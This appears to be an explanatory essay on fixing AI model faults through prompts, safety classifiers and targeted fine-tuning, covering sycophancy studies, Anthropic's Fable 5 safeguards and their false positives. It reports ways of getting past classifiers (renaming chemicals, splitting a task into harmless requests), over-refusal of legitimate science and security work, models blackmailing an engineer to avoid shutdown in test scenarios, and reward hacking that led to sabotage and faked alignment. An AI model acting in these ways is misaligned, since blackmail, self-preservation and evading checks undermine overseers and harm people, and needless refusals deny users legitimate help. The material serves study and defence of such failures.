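OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. The command shows that the instruction is reversible and that the habit was still in the weights. An instruction in Codex's prompt also could not reduce the habit in other products. Across OpenAI's products, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI gives no figure for how well the instruction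 worked in Codex.

This was a reasonable stopgap. The symptom was easy to recognise, a mistaken suppression did little harm, and OpenAI had already changed the training of later models. Sycophancy is a harder case, because wrongly giving way to the user can look just like accepting a valid correction.

### Can an instruction stop sycophancy?

The obvious prompt change is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on yes-or-no debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a remark that leaned one way or the other ("It is certainly the case", "It is certainly not the case") and gave no evidence. Their score compares how often the model says yes in the two conditions:

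S = log₁₀ [P(yes, user leans yes) / P(yes, user leans no)]

The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If a model says yes 60% of the time when the user leans yes and 30% when the user leans no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the remark has no effect, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

Across six models and three sets of 500 items, the scores were mostly positive, and they generally rose when the user sounded more certain. On the debate questions the researchers then tried two remedies. One was a plain instruction not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. It helped some models partly, did least where the user sounded certain, and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected and disagreed with users more than it had without the instruction. (For Claude Opus 4.6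 the paper is inconsistent, describing a partial improvement in one place and an over-correction in another.)

The other remedy was a procedure, shown in the prompt through ten worked examples. In each, the model notes what the user has implied and considers how it would answer if the user had implied the opposite. It then reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had said nothing, and only then decides. When the user sounded fairly certain, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07, meaning it went from being roughly nine times as likely to say yes when the user leaned yes to about 1.2 times as likely. Haiku still over-corrected, with a score of −0.374 when the user sounded certain.

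The difference might have come from room to reason alone rather than the procedure's content, because the plain instruction required a one-word answer while the procedure had the model write out five steps. The debate questions also have no agreed answers, so a lower score means the user had less influence on the answer, but not necessarily that the answer was better.

Bhalla and Gligorić checked that the procedure hadn't stopped the model from responding to evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short passages of evidence on 100 of the questions. When the user leaned yes, the model said yes about 42% of the time without evidence, 57% to 59% with supporting evidence and 28% to 32% with opposing evidence. The answers shifted in the right direction, but the test covered only one model, and that model had also written the evidence.

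### When the user is right

Most tests of sycophancy count only the cases in which a model wrongly gives in, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore asked whether prompts against sycophancy also make models less likely to accept good information.

One experiment recorded a model's answer to a factual multiple-choice question and then added a sentence backing a different option. The sentence backed a wrong option in half of the cases, where the model had been right, and the right option in the other half, where the model had been wrong. It came either from the user ("I believe the answer is C") or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, an expert or a software tool. Two system prompts warned the model only about the user. The mild one asked it to avoid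 being overly agreeable and to check claims before accepting them. The assertive one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because of pushback.

Both prompts also reduced the influence of the trustworthy sources. In four commercial models, the drop in how often a model adopted the user's option had a correlation of 0.87 with the drop in how often it followed the trustworthy source. The correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, where the tests also included activation steering. Differences between models followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's option less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a credible source less often (27% against 98%).

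A high correlation means the two falls went together, but it doesn't give their relative size. A prompt could cut the user's influence by 40 points and the textbook's by 4 points in one model, and by 20 points and 2 points in another, and the correlation would still be perfect. The averages also mix helpful and harmful changes of answer, so a team can't use them to work out how many good corrections a prompt would block.

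Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model may reasonably keep its answer when a user is right but gives no reason, whereas keeping an answer that the textbook contradicts is a failure.

The small open models also did worse on ordinary questions where the user gave no opinion. In this table, the first column of figures is the share of questions on which the model gave up a correct answer under user pressure. MMLU covers academic subjects, and TriviaQA covers general knowledge.

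| Model and prompt | Gave way to the user | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no prompt | 57.4% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mild | 21.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assertive | 43.2% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no prompt | 51.3% | 67.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mild | 48.3% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, assertive | 43.6% | 52.4% | 20.4% |

The mild prompt worked best against sycophancy on Llama and the assertive one on Qwen, so a prompt that suits one model can't be assumed to suit another. The mild prompt also caused Llama's largest losses. Some of those losses may come from how answers were scored, for instance if the scoring program couldn't match a hedged answer to the correct one, because accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, barely changed. Even so, a team that measured only sycophancy would have chosen the mild prompt for Llama and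 missed a 21-point drop on MMLU.

The prompts also did little when users gave an argument for the wrong answer. Llama accepted the wrong answer in 89.7% of those cases without a prompt, 79.2% with the mild prompt and 89.5% with the assertive one.

Lee gives a simple way to work out whether a model's changes of mind are worth suppressing. Let a be the model's accuracy before the user objects, c the share of wrong answers that it then corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The objection changes accuracy by

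Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 66.0%, c was 43.2% and k was 13.6%, so Δ = 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 percentage points. A prompt that stopped the model from changing its answer would have removed all the sycophancy but also lost those 5.7 points. With the 96-token limit, Δ was −1.3 points, so the same prompt would have looked like a small success. The prompt Lee tried, which told the model not to change an answer without a reason, had no measurable effect under the 96-token limit.

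The conflict between resisting pressure and accepting evidence also arises with fine-tuning and activation steering, as Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. It may be less severe in realistic conversations than in multiple-choice tests. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages each. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, and a language model judge never marked any of them down for ignoring good evidence.

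That prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate in sycophancy scenarios from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it made the model more likely to ignore or distort what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. In a separate set of scenarios, the model did this 5.5% of the time without the prompt and 41.8% with it. An instruction against sycophancy may also make a model express needless uncertainty. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that such an instruction cut some errors by up to 6.5 points, but with reasoning switched off, about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers turned into expressions of uncertainty.

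Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, without either model becoming colder. Naming both objectives avoided most of the damage that came from naming only one. Some trade-off remained, because the accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further. The researchers tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it might work less well on other conversations.

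### Which failures suit a prompt change?

A prompt change can fully fix a failure that the prompt caused, as with Grok's three lines. It can also be enough when the model has the right ability but the wrong default, which is often the case with length, tone and format. A team can check for this by asking for the behavior in an ordinary user message. If the model writes a good short answer whenever a user asks for one, the system prompt only has to make short answers the default. The team still has to test hard tasks, where the extra words may have improved the answers.

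An instruction to do more or less of something will probably just move the threshold, so it won't fix poor discrimination. A procedure or a relevant fact is more promising. For example, a chemistry tutor told to "be less cautious" is being instructed to refuse less of everything, but if it is told that "the users are second-year undergraduates on a laboratory course", it can use that fact to judge each request. Whether this improves discrimination in a particular model has to be tested, using both harmful and harmless requests.

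Changing the system prompt can't fix some failures. No instruction to Claude Opus 4 would have gotten an answer to the biology student whose request a classifier had blocked. And if a model serves many products, a fault in its weights must be fixed in training, because each product has its own prompt and outside developers write theirs without knowing about the fault.

Prompt repairs also go out of date. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 advises developers not to carry over every instruction from older models, because the extra detail can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. The guide reserves words like "NEVER" for rules that must always hold, such as security rules. The goblin instruction was written for the same model and begins with "Never", so it looks even more like a stopgap.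 Anthropic later cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its Fable 5 models after finding that more instructions and examples no longer reliably improved the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

A team that adds a stopgap should therefore record the model and finding it was for, and set a date for trying to delete it. For the goblin line, the natural date is the release of the first model trained on the filtered data. The team can then run Codex with and without the line and count how often it mentions goblins in each case.

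## When does adding a classifier help, and whom does it block by mistake?

A classifier works outside the main model, so a team can add one without retraining that model. In June 2026, outside researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, and the company had a new classifier ready by the end of the month. A classifier usually also blocks some harmless requests that the main model would have answered well.

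### Thresholds and safety margins

An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, a batch of tokens at a time, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Each can miss harmful content. For example, if a user tells the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, the answer looks harmless on its own. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request, which makes the substitution much easier to detect.

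The system acts only if the score reaches a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones, just as a lower c does for a model's own refusals. Developers can choose the threshold by first deciding what rate of false positives to allow. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got past each one.

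A developer can also set the threshold lower than the known harmful requests seem to need, which leaves what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin reduces missed harmful requests and weakens jailbreaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that openly harmful requests score at least 80 out of 100. With the threshold at 80, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 can get a request through. With the threshold at 60, the same disguise fails, but the system also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80. Those requests are likely to come from people with good reasons to ask about a dangerous subject, such as nurses, biology students and security engineers.

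### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. Let p be the share of all requests that are harmful, T the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags) and F the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that it flags). Then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 99% of harmful requests (T) and 0.5% of harmless ones (F). In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is about 2%, because only 99 of the roughly 5,100 flagged requests are harmful, although it classifies about 99.5% of all requests correctly.

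| Share harmful | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |

When harmful requests are this rare, lowering the false positive rate raises precision a great deal, while raising the detection rate hardly changes it. Precision also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, so it can't be taken directly from a benchmark. On a test set in which half of the requests are harmful, the classifier in the first row would have a precision of 99.5%.

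A precision of 2% means that 49 of every 50 blocks are mistaken. That may be acceptable for a classifier that stops help with biological weapons, but it would be unreasonable for one that stops rude jokes.

False flags are also spread unevenly across users. If biology questions make up 1% of traffic and all 5,000 false flags in the first row are for biology questions, the system blocks about half of those questions, while the overall false positive rate is still only 0.5%. An audit should therefore report F separately for people who work on topics close to the forbidden subject.

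Fable 5 had this problem at its launch. Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but independent testers, whose questions leaned more towards science and security, got higher rates. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index went to a weaker model, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

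### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Fable 5's classifiers build on a method that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. One rule might permit college chemistry homework while another forbids the synthesis of chemical weapons. A language model generates example conversations from the rules, and the developers train the classifier on those examples.

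The first version has been replaced, but its drawbacks explain the later design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

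Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design, with separate input and output classifiers, and compared it with three newer ones. Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
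|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the savings come from running the expensive classifier only where a cheap one has raised a suspicion. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cost per conversation, as a share of running the larger classifier on everything, is therefore

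1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cheap classifier can be wrong quite often without annoying anybody, because its flags lead to a second check and not to a refusal.

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of internal activity the main model has already produced while answering. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at roughly 1%.

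OpenAI uses a similar cascade for biology, with a first stage that checks only whether the text concerns biology. Anthropic trained its own first stage to look for jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the rebuilt old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't have come from the new architecture. Better training data, a different threshold or different traffic may explain it. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade but uses much less compute.

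The evidence that exchange classifiers improve security is good for the group as a whole and weaker for the final system alone. Attackers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the old design's rate. On the final system, they found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with 3.7 expected. Even if the final system were no more secure than the old design, attackers would find one or none about one time in nine.

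Even a very low refusal rate can burden a particular group. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

### Refusing or falling back

In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, and users saw a notice about the switch.

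A false positive does much less harm when a fallback model answers the flagged question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least 37% of the questions, but most users of the apps just got a slightly weaker answer when that happened.

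*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) argues for accepting such a system because Anthropic wouldn't have released the model without safeguards, so users would realistically have got Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a fair defence of the launch, but it is weaker for biologists, who got Opus nearly all the time anyway.

Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do much harm with the request. For biology, Anthropic relies on the gap in ability between Fable 5 and the Opus models. Without such a gap, a developer has to refuse the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning among the requests that Opus 5 blocks outright.

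The harm from a false positive depends on how the product handles it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. Outside developers who use the API get a block instead, unless they have set up a fallback. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a researcher's saved notes could trigger a switch during an unrelated conversation.

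### Fable 5 from launch to August

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Most requests about biology and chemistry were redirected to Opus 4.8. The company reasoned that a broad classifier would let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner.

Complaints began immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a journalist who was moved to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?", though the question worked soon afterwards. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, wrote that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

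The main model did not cause the mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 includes a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, run without the classifiers. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them with no system prompt and 0.59% with the Claude.ai system prompt. An auditor who tested the model only without the classifiers would have found almost no over-refusal.

Another complaint concerned a safeguard that deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when it detected work on building frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and on 10 June the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these interventions visible.

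In the explanation Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Attackers who see every block can keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through, and blocking a wider range of prompts makes that harder. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the switch to a visible safeguard. But a hidden false positive does more damage to the user, who can't appeal or switch models and may rely on a bad answer. It also corrupts audits, because a tester would record the weakened answer as a lack of ability.

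On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. The researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things. It classified the bypass as minor because it reached only into the safety margin.

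Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the reported technique and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers who tested the safeguards called them very strong. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase.

The 99% is the classifier's detection rate for the one known technique it was built to stop, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would detect unreported attacks. The repair made things harder for programmers, who had nothing to do with the bypass. Anthropic itself described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so the repair seems to have moved the boundary of what is allowed more than it improved judgement, although there was obvious political pressure to make it.

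Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes a more ambitious revision. The company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify permitted harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

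### Did the revisions let more harmful requests through?

An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from better discrimination, a higher threshold or both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old classifier flagged 99% of harmful biology requests and 40% of harmless ones, and that the new one flags only 6% of harmless ones, which is 85% fewer. If the new classifier still catches 99% of harmful requests, d' has risen from 2.58 to 3.88. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, d' would have stayed at 2.58, and the classifier would have missed about 15% of harmful requests instead of 1%, with the same reduction in false positives.

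Anthropic's announcement doesn't include enough evidence to show which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic states that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use content has both beneficial and dangerous applications). The announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change, no number of test cases and no result for disguised requests. Retraining on a more detailed constitution can improve a classifier's ability to tell harmful content from harmless content, so some real gain is likely, but its size is unknown.

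The meaning of the 85% also changed. In August it described all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two quantities differ because the first includes correct flags and questions from professional researchers.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day with revised cybersecurity safeguards that produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Such requests no longer trigger a block, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that developers had been looking to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, so the reduction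 mattered to them whatever its cause. An auditor who wants to measure the classifier itself should label the old and new results under the same policy.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish evidence on misses. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, so the test can't show further improvement. This result is reassuring about obvious cases, but the test can't distinguish two good classifiers on hard ones. In a separate sample of defensive coding work, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

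Changing a classifier's threshold cannot fully prevent attacks assembled from harmless requests, because a classifier that examines one conversation has little to detect if no conversation contains anything harmful. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working attacks and never succeeded with that model alone. In ten sessions, however, they got useful pieces by splitting a task into requests that were each harmless and never mentioning the goal. In four of those sessions, they ended up with a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

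Monitoring after the answer also provides evidence on misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, after each response, writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involved misuse. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. The stronger classifier is the standard here, so harmful conversations that both systems missed don't lower the 78%.

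If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, those rates would give a precision below 1%, which is far too low for blocking. The method is more useful for deciding what a person or a stronger classifier should examine next. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, though we can't calculate a miss rate for any of them from this.

All of these figures describe traffic on which the classifiers run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's biology classifiers on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The same setting turned off the logs, so a team that watched only the rate of flags would not have noticed the problem.

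### Recognisable subjects and matters of judgement

Classifiers work best when the text shows what is wrong. Questions about nuclear weapons, for example, use a distinctive vocabulary, and experts can write down which details are dangerous. Anthropic built a classifier for these questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In preliminary tests on a few hundred synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the weapons questions and had no false positives.

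The second result is weaker than it sounds. With no false positives, the overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that almost three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. If there were 400 prompts, only about 110 were harmless. Zero errors in 110 prompts is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%, which would be far too high in ordinary traffic.

Biology is harder because the same subject can serve good and bad purposes. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier can recognise that a request concerns toxins, but the wording may not reveal the purpose. Information about the user can help in those cases, so Anthropic has access programmes for verified biologists and security workers.

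Sycophancy doesn't even have a characteristic subject that a classifier could detect. The reply "You're right, the answer is C" is sycophantic if the correct answer is B, but good if it is C. The classifier therefore has to work out the correct answer, and a small classifier will often be worse at this than the model it is checking. Sycophantic advice is even harder to detect, because the classifier would need to determine which correction or alternative the answer should have included. The three large models that graded responses against OpenAI's Model Spec agreed only moderately, so labels for training such a classifier would be quite noisy.

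Rarity is the obstacle for weapons classifiers, but not for sycophancy classifiers. Suppose that 10% of answers are sycophantic and that a classifier catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. Its precision is 28%, much higher than the 2% in the earlier example, but it would still needlessly interrupt 18% of all conversations.

It is also unclear what the system should do with a flagged answer. If it refuses, the user gets no answer. If a weaker model answers instead, it may give in to the user more often, as Claude Sonnet 5 did compared with Opus 5 in the multiple-choice tests described earlier.

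A classifier can still help if the team uses it to recognise a subject rather than sycophantic answers. For example, it could flag conversations in which a user mentions stopping a medicine. The system could then send those conversations to a stronger model or add to the prompt a procedure for checking the user's claims. A user flagged by mistake would only get a slower, more careful reply.

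## When does targeted fine-tuning repair the behaviour and not only the test score?

When a fault lies in the model's weights, the lasting repair is more training. Developers do targeted fine-tuning in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the team collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. For a prompt x and a good answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

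L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them. Supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on good examples, and reinforcement learning on a good scorer. OpenAI's goblins came from a bad scorer, which is why the company removed the reward that favoured them.

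Training a model on prompts similar to those it failed in an audit can raise its audit score without fully repairing the behaviour. Suppose the failing prompts are all chemistry questions from students, and the team generates thousands more like them for training. The retrained model might answer nearly all such questions and still refuse a pharmacist who asks the same thing in other words. It would pass a repeat of the audit, so the team could no longer use the audit to detect the remaining fault.

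### Anthropic's repair of agentic misalignment

Anthropic met this problem after auditing its Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This is an extreme trade-off failure, in which the model pursues its assigned goal at the expense of honesty and human control. In one transcript, a model told to serve American interests reasons that it can't do so once decommissioned, and decides to exploit a man's affair.

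In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began the repair by looking for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems from its original training text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

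The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it acted harmfully in "honeypots", scenarios in which a harmful act would help the model reach its goal. The main test averaged the results from three honeypots, where the harmful acts were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
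| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

For the 15% result, Claude generated scenarios much like those in the test, and a judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not do what the scenario tempted it to do. Training on about 10,000 of these examples had surprisingly little effect.

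The researchers elicited ethical reasoning by adding instructions to the system prompt while generating the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The best instructions were to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant refused the bait in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain its refusal in terms of its values when the instructions were added. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so a difference in the number of examples is unlikely to explain the improvement.

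The advice conversations look much less like the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong in an earlier automated shutdown, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

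The advice-trained model also got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more situations, ahead of the models trained on the small and large test-like sets. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

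Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test distribution can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They make an exception for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. Training on the test cases is sensible there because the cases and the fault are nearly the same thing. By that reasoning, fixing the refusals over "unsafe" code in Rust might need only examples about Rust, while fixing a general tendency to refuse on seeing alarming words would need much more varied data.

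### What made the advice data work

Claude drafted each prompt, reviewed and rewrote it, and answered it under a system prompt that encouraged good values. It then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the prompt rewrites raised the rate of harmful actions from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the answer rewrites raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no repair.

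The researchers conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples alone. The ablation supports a slightly weaker claim, because rewriting may also have improved other aspects of the answers, such as their tone, their accuracy and the actions they recommended. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from the explanations.

The honeypots also measure only harmful actions. An agent that had started asking for permission before every step would score just as well as one with better judgement. A team using this method should add scenarios that test whether the agent still acts firmly on its own when it ought to.

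Kutasov and colleagues tried two other kinds of training. The first used documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, which resembled web text and books more than conversations. In one experiment, a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The second added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but it improved slightly faster on the honeypots when they were included.

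Anthropic has also had Claude search for repairs by itself. For all 10 alignment failures it worked on, Claude found a method that improved the target scores without reducing the trained model's capabilities. The best methods also worked on alignment tests withheld from Claude during the search, so they had not only fitted the target tests.

### How easily later training can undo the repair

Training a model on documents about good principles may be a weak repair if later training data conflict with those principles. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns trading ships to routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for choosing ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to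 the same choice.

When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This version followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation, the two versions were about equally likely to know the rules and claim to prefer them to profit. An auditor who only asked the model about its values would have missed the difference.

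Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples also had a weak effect on behaviour. After fine-tuning that always favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never exposed to the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules but did not demonstrate them.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect in another model, Gemma-4-26B. Some of its reasoning contained word-for-word quotations from the charter, but the model still chose the profitable ship. Anthropic found that the benefit survives reinforcement learning, but its rewards favoured harmless behaviour, while those in the shipping experiment didn't distinguish between the two motives. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Even so, a team that repairs a model with documents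 should search its other training data for examples that reward the old behaviour.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests that check its program. Models that learned to cheat this way also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims, although nobody had trained them to do either.

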